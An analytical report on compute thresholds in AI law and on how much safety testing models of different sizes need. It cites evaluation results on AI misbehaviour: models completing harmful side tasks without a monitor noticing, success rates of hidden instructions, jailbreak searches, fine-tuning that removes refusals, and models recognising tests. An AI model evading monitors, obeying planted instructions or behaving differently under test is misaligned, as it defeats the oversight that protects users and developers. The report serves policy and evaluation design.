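California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that has trained such a model, or started to, must publish a report when it releases one and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

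All four models in the table are below California's threshold, including the one that the EU presumes to have systemic risk. Most Claude models released in 2026 may be below it too, if their reported training compute includes post-training. In that case, SB 53 wouldn't require a release report for them. Anthropic would still have to meet the law's duties for any model above the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set thresholds of 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, both of which a model had to meet. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have included some small models that the EU's method of counting leaves out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's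 law, including the same $500 million revenue test. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has also taken up a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

The United States has no equivalent federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It was stricter for models trained mainly on biological sequences, whereas the EU's first tier leaves out specialised models that don't generate language, images or video.

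South Korea also sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the safety duties in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, but the duties apply only if a system meets further conditions on how advanced and how risky it is. China's 2023 rules on generative AI have no size threshold. They apply to services offered to the public, and a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

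## Is size a sound basis for regulation?

Regulators who set a compute threshold assume that training compute is a fair guide to how dangerous a model could be. This assumption is most accurate for models trained in similar ways at about the same time. It becomes less accurate as training methods improve and as more of a model's ability comes from work done after pretraining.

### The case for compute thresholds

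The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compared ways of deciding which developers a safety law should cover. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the group behind it after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. The report judged training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but recommended combining it with other measures.

A developer has to reserve processors well in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before the run begins. A regulator can therefore ask for safety plans while the model is still in training. Test results come later, when the developer may already be using the model internally or someone may have stolen it.

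Compute figures are also hard to dispute. An auditor can check the number of processors, their speed and the hours they ran against a company's cloud and electricity bills. Two experts who agree on what to count should get nearly the same number of operations, even if they disagree about whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

Compute has a predictable effect on pretraining loss, and models with lower loss tend to have broader abilities. It also costs money, so a high threshold leaves small developers alone. If a processor achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour (round figures, for illustration), a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

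10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million

and a run of 10^25 FLOP about $14 million. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1 million, so a university or start-up could do it without coming near either threshold.

A regulator can use a size threshold to choose which models to examine, so the threshold doesn't have to identify dangerous models by itself. Suppose 1,000 new models appear in a year, five of them dangerous, and 20 exceed the threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. Examining those 20 would find 80% of the dangerous models with 2% of the work of examining all 1,000. If more efficient training moved two of the four below the threshold, the same rule would find only 40%.

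### Objections and replies

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that efficiency gains had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^24 in about four and a half.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that efficient methods help large training runs too, so new abilities would still appear first in models above the threshold. Testing those models would give regulators some warning of what smaller ones could do later. Legislators can also change the threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, in February 2025, and the number of models above any fixed threshold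 grows quickly. A law meant for the few most advanced models therefore has to raise its threshold over time, while a law meant for every model capable of a certain harm has to lower it.

California and the EU both count post-training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, toward a model's total training compute. But some kinds of training add much more capability than others for the same compute. DeepSeek turned a 7-billion-parameter model into a strong mathematical reasoner with about 800,000 examples. If those averaged 5,000 tokens each, they came to 4 billion tokens, which would barely raise the total for a model already trained on trillions. A law can deal with this by requiring new tests after any large gain in ability, however little compute the gain took.

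A training threshold doesn't count the compute used to run a model. With 10^21 FLOP, a user could have an 8-billion-parameter model attempt a problem 2.5 million times, writing 25,000 tokens each time. This much compute is about 0.14% of what was used to train the model and would cost about $1,400 at the prices above. The real cost would be higher, because processors are less efficient at writing text than at training. Checking that many answers is easier for computer code than for laboratory work. A regulator can't count these attempts in advance, but it can require testers to give a model a generous compute budget.

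Distillation lets a developer get much of a large model's ability without paying for its training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. Distillation is only part of that advantage, because followers also adopt efficiency gains that the leaders have already proved, and some train on the same reinforcement learning tasks.

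The best reply to the objection about distillation is that a student model usually learns what its teacher could already do. If the teacher was above the threshold, its developer should have tested it for dangerous abilities. But the teacher's safeguards may not carry over to the student, and people who could never have used the teacher without supervision may be able to use the student. The tests a threshold requires can therefore identify a new dangerous ability without limiting its spread.

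Narrow models cause a different problem because their danger may have little to do with general ability. EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, ESM3, has 98 billion parameters and works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. Its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One argument made in 2026 is that ESM3 still qualifies as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

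The compute figure doesn't rule out designation, since the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. It would be harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model at all. It produces proteins instead of text, speech, images or video, so it fails the Commission's indicative test. Supporters of designation would have to show that the ability to do many different protein tasks amounts to "significant generality". The Commission's treatment of chess and transcription models suggests that it would disagree, although its guidelines aren't binding.

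A separate threshold for each dangerous field would cover such models more directly. President Biden's order had one for biology, which ESM3 exceeds about tenfold. Compute would still be a crude measure of biological risk, which depends heavily on the training data. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences from the data for its small open version of ESM3, a precaution that barely changes the amount of compute. Legislators would also have to work out in advance which fields need their own threshold.

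### Claude's training compute and Anthropic's proposal

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute goes into training Claude. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, including some that advanced the frontier. This undermines the argument that new abilities will appear first in models above the threshold.

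The published accounts of McCandlish's statement give no compute total for any individual model and no method of counting. The method could matter for models close to the threshold. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is below 10^26 if only pretraining is counted, but above it if both are. Outsiders also can't tell which models make up "most".

An earlier disclosure is easier to quantify. According to a writer quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the prices assumed above, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but according to McCandlish, most of those released in 2026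 still didn't reach 10^26 FLOP.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single training run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a limit on individual runs would miss most of the activity that distinguishes a frontier developer from other companies.

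According to IT之家, McCandlish claimed that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Its report gives no compute figures for the models involved, so the claim is hard to check.

Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and in June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold. The framework published by Anthropic (2026) would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

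- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test is an important addition to the revenue test in California's law because a well-funded laboratory can build a frontier model before it has many customers. Covered developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

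Critics have long accused Anthropic of supporting rules that favour established companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming start-ups. The simplest version of this complaint does not fit the June proposal well, because the proposal would exempt a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending, whatever it trained.

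The complaint is more convincing for companies just large enough to be covered. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. The largest developers would also have less new work, because they already publish safety frameworks and system cards. Some of the proposed duties would also help them commercially. Developers would monitor for unauthorised distillation and report it to the government and to each other, which could make their models harder for smaller rivals to copy.

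McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would therefore have more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. This is a reason to doubt that the proposal is purely self-serving. It also means that the current American threshold favors efficient developers, because a rival that needs more compute to build an equally capable model must meet duties they avoid.

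### Testing capability, regulating firms or counting users

A rule based on capability would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took to train, whether it was a protein model, a distilled model or a small model with unusually good post-training. But testers can miss abilities that they don't know how to draw out, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The results also come only after training, and expert testing of each model costs money. Because there are many more models than testers, regulators would still need a cheap way to decide which models to test first, and training compute is an obvious candidate.

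Kaplan favours using a broad index such as Epoch's alongside other measures. A developer can't easily lower its product's score on such an index without making the product worse. But the index measures general ability, so a specialised model such as ESM3, which can't answer most of the questions, would appear harmless.

Rules for firms apply to a company's whole operation instead of one model at a time. They can cover internal models, security against theft and the compute spent on experiments, none of which depends on the size of the final training run. They are also fairly cheap to administer, because large companies already track their revenue and research spending. However, they can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A developer that publishes its weights for free may have little revenue, and one that builds on other people's models may spend far less than $1 billion on research.

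The California report was sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's general size, since a supermarket chain can be very large and do hardly any AI research. Tests based on AI revenue and AI spending avoid this problem, but they require a rule for deciding which parts of a conglomerate's accounts count as AI. A firm-based rule can also create paperwork for harmless models if it imposes the same duties on everything a large company releases.

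Reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model, is a better guide than size to how many people an ordinary fault could affect. An assistant on 100 million phones could give bad medical advice to a great many people even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP. Hosted services can easily count their users. Developers of open-weight models can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Reach also becomes known only after release, and it doesn't measure the harm that one skilled attacker could do by using a model once.

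### Limiting pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed another measure in November 2026. Under his plan, developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wouldn't pass each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a compute count leaves out. If a better method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a loss limit still applies.

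Pachocki's evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Fluent conversation appeared at a loss of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that he calls transformative below 0.8. He expects more abilities of that kind between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after about four months. Yet Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

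A common limit also requires companies to measure their models the same way. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code, kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft soon published a comparable figure for its MAI-2 Base model. thezvi reports that OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test set and that both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

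With different tokenizers, the numbers can mislead. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts text into shorter pieces gives a lower figure for equally good predictions. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that developers may need to report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 0.60 and averages 3 bytes. Both losses equal 0.29 bits per byte, so the models predict the text equally well. Yet a rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.70 nats per token would stop the second and allow the first.

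This correction doesn't settle which text to test on. Pachocki notes that loss on code is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. The same would be true of a model that specialises in biology. Developers would need a broad, secret test set that an outside body could run on every company's models, and would have to agree on how much weight to give each kind of text.

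Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki himself lists the same weakness. 机器之心 adds that, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's capability scores haven't accelerated as much as its loss has since early 2026. The relationship between loss and capability is therefore unstable even within one company.

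Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives or let the test text drift away from the format of the training data. None of this need harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a simple illustration, saying that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 200 contained a Z and the loss on those tokens rose from 1 to 12, the average would rise by

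(12 − 1) / 200 = 0.055

That is nearly the whole gap between MAI-2 Base (0.819) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761).

The third drawback affects small models most directly. Since loss depends partly on the number of parameters, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to train smaller base models much harder with reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that this could be more dangerous, because intense reinforcement learning amplifies the misbehaviour that even one flawed task encourages. His evidence includes misalignment scores, which he calls preliminary, that fall from Claude Haiku 5.5 to the larger Fable 5.2. The risk that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning is plausible without those scores, but the claim that smaller base models increase the danger depends on them.

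Larsen and colleagues are more favourable. They think a loss limit would be good, though weaker than other proposals for slowing development, and that it could be part of a better plan. Kaplan's proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability indexes, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside each company would test unreleased models, and developers would wait for a period before using a new model to help build its successor. This would cover much more than any single number, but it would require far more access and judgement, and companies can dispute judgements more easily than a FLOP count.

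### One small model under each rule

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B shows how differently these rules treat the same model. It has open weights, and its pretraining took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A distilled model of the same size from this project far outscored GPT-4o on AIME 2024.

| Rule | Does it cover Qwen3-8B? |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Yes, with basic documentation duties in the EU |
| 10^25 FLOP | No, it is at about a sixth of the threshold |
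| 10^26 FLOP | No, it is at less than a fiftieth |
| Dangerous-capability test | Only if someone tests it and it passes the danger level |
| Firm-based rule | Probably, because Alibaba is large |
| Reach | Uncertain, because nobody can count all the users |
| Pretraining loss | Almost certainly not |

Under Anthropic's proposal, Alibaba would be a covered developer if it had trained any model above 10^25 FLOP and met the revenue or spending test. Qwen3-8B wouldn't need its own system card because it is below the compute threshold. But a covered developer's six-monthly risk reports must include every model it serves to outside users, so Alibaba's reports could still cover Qwen3-8B. A start-up that had trained an identical model would have no duties under the proposal.

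A company that downloads Qwen3-8B doesn't have to register with Alibaba, so the model could be very widely used without reaching the EU's threshold of 10,000 registered business users.

Anyone can measure an open-weight model's loss on public text, which is an advantage over closed models. But OpenAI's test set is private and Qwen uses a different tokenizer, so there is no comparable figure for Qwen3-8B. Its loss would very probably be well above a limit intended for the next generation of frontier models, because a model with 8 billion parameters can store only a limited amount of information.

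All of these answers describe the model as Alibaba released it. A user could fine-tune Qwen3-8B on dangerous material for a few hundred dollars, and the compute total, developer and number of users would stay almost the same. A capability test could detect the difference, but only if someone knew the modified copy existed and tested it.

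## How much testing should a model of a given size get?

Developers already test their small models less than their large ones, mostly by dropping the tests that need human experts. They argue that a small model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a more capable one that has been fully tested. This is a good argument about the small model's capabilities but a weak one about its behavior.

### What two laboratories leave out

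Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose parameter counts for their closed models, so "small" here means the cheapest model in a family.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Haiku 5.5 as meeting its CB-1 threshold, the level at which a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Because Haiku isn't at the frontier, the company ran only automated tests of these abilities and skipped those involving human experts and participants. Large models get both kinds. For example, *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probing by experts and a trial with human participants.

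Anthropic compared Haiku 5.5 with other models to decide whether it met the higher thresholds. It estimated that Haiku was much less able to help develop new biological weapons than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. None of those models met CB-2, the threshold for this ability, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku didn't either. It reasoned the same way about Haiku's ability to speed up AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic had made a similar argument for Claude Sonnet 5, which scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research.

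Anthropic did test Haiku's behaviour directly, noting that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer didn't intend. The table compares Haiku with Opus 5.5. The figures for cyber operations come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage cyber challenges completed | 3.3% | 67.6% |
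| Harmful side task completed without a monitor noticing, with reasoning hidden | 6% | 49% |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Chance that hidden instructions succeed within 15 attempts | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Opus is far more capable than Haiku, but its results would have been a poor guide to how well Haiku resists hidden instructions. Haiku was vulnerable mainly when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% in coding. An attack that fails against Opus may therefore work against Haiku if a company uses Haiku for the same job because it is cheaper.

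The comparison of capabilities has weak points too. Haiku did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. This probably adds little danger because Haiku struggled to design new sequences from its predictions, but it shows that a model with lower overall ability can still lead in a narrow field. The argument also relies on the assessment of the larger model being correct. If Anthropic had underestimated Opus 5.5, it could have underestimated Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well.

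A low success rate can still matter when a model is cheap to run, because an attacker can try many times. With its cybersecurity safeguards off, Haiku exploited known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine in 4 of 410 runs, or about 1%. If runs were independent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 62% of the time, and an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit worked. But repetition would help much less if all four successes came from one easy flaw, which is possible. Testers can check this by making many attempts at each flaw and reporting the results for each.

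OpenAI's cheapest models also get much of the testing that its largest ones do. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family (Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least expensive) as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology, a level that calls for extra safeguards. It also tested all three for resistance to instructions hidden in search results and function calls. Terra scored best, at 0.946, followed by Sol at 0.910 and Luna at 0.897, so resistance didn't rise steadily with size.

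Only Sol went through a simulated deployment, in which OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply. This test can detect quite rare failures. For example, it predicted that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI said it left out Terra and Luna because it was still expanding its use of the method. That reason is practical and unrelated to risk, and a cheap model intended for heavy use is a good candidate for a test of rare failures.

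New small models can soon reach danger thresholds that earlier ones stayed below. In October 2025, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a lighter safety standard than its larger models because it judged the weapons risk to be limited. A year later, Haiku 5.5 needed the same chemical and biological safeguards as Opus 5. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models to count as High in both fields. Developers therefore have to repeat the capability tests for each generation, even if the previous small model passed easily.

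Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat, so cost is a much weaker reason for dropping them than for dropping human trials. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for shorter prompts. At that price, 10,000 test prompts, each with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, would cost $6. Testing agents that work through many steps costs more. *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)* lists costs of $3.41 for one benchmark of scientific programming and $65.31 for a small set of software engineering tasks.

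### A worst-case test for open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so testing it as released reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. OpenAI therefore took the attacker's role before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an imagined attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a lot of compute.

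The company first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version to browse the web and answer questions using expert data on biological risks, and another to solve hacking challenges. Its safety advisers concluded that neither version reached High.

The biology results were close enough to expert level to need several tests. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model scored higher than an 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none scored higher than the experts' consensus (80%). The models did worse at finding mistakes in written laboratory procedures. OpenAI had scientists write 156 questions for this test from procedures they had used themselves, and no model reached the 80th-percentile expert's score of 36.4%.

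The version trained for hacking scored only 3 points below OpenAI's closed o3 model on professional-level cybersecurity challenges. But no model completed any of five simulated network attacks, even with hints. These zero scores support the conclusion that the model was below High, but they don't show how far below.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add to what people could already download. It first compared gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the adversarially trained gpt-oss generally did better than R1, which had no such training. After Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, OpenAI found that both came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. On one set of questions, the rival models had neither web browsing nor adversarial training, so a fairer comparison might have put them further ahead.

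This comparison shows only whether a model is more dangerous than existing open models, not whether it is safe. If a new open model is acceptable whenever it is about as dangerous as the last one, ten releases could each add 3 points to a biology score, for a total of 30, without any single increase looking important. The result also depends on timing, because two models released partway through the assessment changed the baseline. OpenAI also used a fixed danger level, which avoids both problems.

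Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined, for example, to rerun every test with a system that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little further gain.

OpenAI did this adversarial training only on the 120-billion-parameter model. The 20-billion version answered 6.7% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 16.8% for the larger one, which supports the assumption that it would also know less biology. The gap was much smaller in programming, where the smaller model scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the larger one scored 62.4%. If the larger model had been close to the danger level in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have needed to train and test the smaller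 one separately.

The results were easier to apply because OpenAI did the post-training with most of the parameters already stored at about 4 bits, and users download the model in that same form. Many other developers test a 16-bit model that most people will run only in compressed form.

### The EU's rule for "similarly safe" models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a formal version of the argument from a larger model. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The code normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, but a developer can skip this for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

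The reference model must normally have been through the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the code assumes for models the developer built itself. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
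- The new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A compressed copy that runs on the same servers behind the same filters would usually meet all three conditions. If the developer moves that copy to phones, the copy loses the filters and monitoring, and may fail the first and third conditions even though its benchmark scores have gone down.

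A distilled sibling is a harder case because it would usually meet the benchmark condition, but distillation often fails to carry over refusals. DeepSeek's distilled Llama, for example, refused far less reliably than Meta's model of the same size. A developer that knew of such a difference couldn't use the rule, but one that hadn't tested refusals might not know, and the benchmarks alone wouldn't reveal it.

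Many of the smaller models in a family will never need the rule, because they fall below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. The rule is more useful for a mid-priced model that is above the threshold but less capable than the developer's flagship.

A sibling that is slightly weaker than the reference can still fail the requirement to score no higher on all relevant benchmarks. If it has a 90% chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark, it would score lower on all of 20 independent benchmarks only 12% of the time. The allowance for small differences prevents most of these false alarms. Without it, developers would have a reason to run fewer benchmarks.

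Research on how well results transfer supports the rule more for abilities than for behaviour. Benchmarks can show that a model knows less biology than its sibling, provided testers try equally hard to get the best performance from both. Jailbreaks transfer much less reliably. Chang and colleagues found this even for models that differed only in their random seed. Alignment doesn't consistently follow size either. Haiku 4.5 misbehaved less than its larger siblings, while Haiku 5.5 misbehaved more. Testers can therefore reasonably use the rule to carry over conclusions about the upper limit of a model's abilities, but they would need to retest refusals, resistance to attack and misaligned behaviour.

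### What should decide the amount of testing

The scheme in the rest of this section is this report's own synthesis, not an official or industry standard. It bases the amount of testing on what could go wrong and whether anyone could correct it, and uses size only as a rough first guide.

| Factor | Why it matters | What it adds to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Limits how much the model could help someone do serious harm | Automated tests for every model, and human trials near a danger threshold |
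| Open weights | Anyone can remove the refusals | Adversarial fine-tuning before release |
| Number of users | Rare faults happen often | Much larger samples of ordinary requests |
| Tools and permissions | A mistake becomes an action | Tests with hidden instructions and chances to exceed permissions |
| Kinds of input | Refusals of text may not extend to images or sound | Safety tests for each input and for combinations |
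| Recall | A developer can't withdraw downloaded weights | More testing before release |

The number of users has the largest effect on how many trials a test needs. A test with no failures in 300 trials rules out only failure rates above about 1%. If 100 million people each sent ten requests a day, a failure in one request per million would occur 1,000 times a day. Ruling out that rate would take about 3 million trials with no failures.

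### A phone model with 3 billion parameters

Suppose a company puts a 4-bit vision-language model on phones to answer questions about photographs and what is on the screen. A reasonable first step is to run inexpensive automated tests of biology, chemistry and hacking on the uncompressed model, which gives a better estimate of maximum ability. If it scores far below a model that has already had a full assessment, human trials would add little.

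The company should test behaviour on the 4-bit model, with the instructions and filters that will be on the phone. The tests should cover harmful requests in text, in images and in harmless-looking pairs of the two, and distinguish refusals from failures to understand the request. The company should also test ordinary questions where a mistake could hurt someone, such as one about the dose on a medicine label, and include a blind baseline.

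Even 3 million trials need little computing. At 1,000 tokens each, including the image, the arithmetic comes to

2 × (3 × 10^9) × 1,000 × (3 × 10^6) = 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP

or about $25 at the illustrative prices used earlier for training, though the real cost would be several times higher. Grading would cost much more. If people checked 1% of the replies at one minute each, they would need 500 hours.

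The company should test a model more if its score in a dangerous field approaches that of a model that needed special safeguards, or if attacks succeed much more often with images or after compression. It should also run new tests when the model gets a new permission, such as sending messages or making payments. Haiku 5.5's results suggest that hidden instructions on the screen deserve particular attention.

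Screening can't show what people will ask once the model is on their phones. Someone might also copy the weights from a phone and retrain them. If that seems likely, the company should treat the model as open-weight.

### An open model with 30 billion parameters

A model of this size can run on one consumer graphics card, as Meta's Muse Glimmer does, and its developer can't take it back once it is released. The gpt-oss assessment is a good template for testing it. The developer should train one copy to comply with harmful requests and other copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then give them web access and many attempts at each task.

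A basic version is affordable, since training a 30-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $250 at the same illustrative prices. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate attempts to learn from. Specialist data and expert graders may cost far more than the computing.

Testers should measure maximum ability on the full-precision weights and test refusals on the 4-bit copies that most people will run. If the model takes images, the dangerous-capability tests should include them. OpenAI noted that gpt-oss was of limited use in laboratory work that depends on seeing, because it handled only text. That reassurance wouldn't apply to a vision-language model.

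When a developer compares its model with other open models, it should give each one the same tools and adversarial training. If the retrained model comes close to a danger threshold, or clearly beats every open model in a dangerous field, the developer should hold the release for human trials and outside review. It should do so even if the model scores well on refusals, since users can remove the refusals.

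Tests before release cannot account for better training methods or tools developed later. Public weights may stay in use for years, so a result just below the threshold is weak support for release. A developer could require a wide margin, or first offer the model through a hosted service and publish the weights after seeing how people use it.

### A hosted frontier model

The most capable model has no stronger model in its family to compare it with, so it needs the full assessment, including automated tests, trials that measure how much the model helps people, probing by experts and independent evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Much of the testing for such a model has to check whether the safeguards hold.

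Testers need at least two versions of a model. They need one with the safeguards off, to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them, and the complete service, including its filters and monitors, to measure how hard the safeguards are to get past. Tests should also cover image input, long tasks with tools and every level of reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computation in parallel. However, OpenAI tested Pro separately where the extra computation could change the risk. Smaller models should also be tested separately where giving them more computation per answer could change the risk.

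This work is expensive. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 GPUs to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million before any human testing. A start-up with a 3-billion-parameter model couldn't reasonably match that, but the cost is small for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

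If the model crosses a new danger threshold, the developer should restrict access and test the safeguards again before widening it. The developer should also delay release after finding a jailbreak that works across many requests or an attempt to get around a monitor. If the model often recognises tests, the developer should rely more on simulated deployments and on monitoring real use.

The developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model after release, so testing can continue while people use it. If someone stole the weights, the developer could not correct or withdraw the stolen copy, and the filters and monitors would no longer apply to it. Test results with the safeguards off would then be the better guide to the danger.
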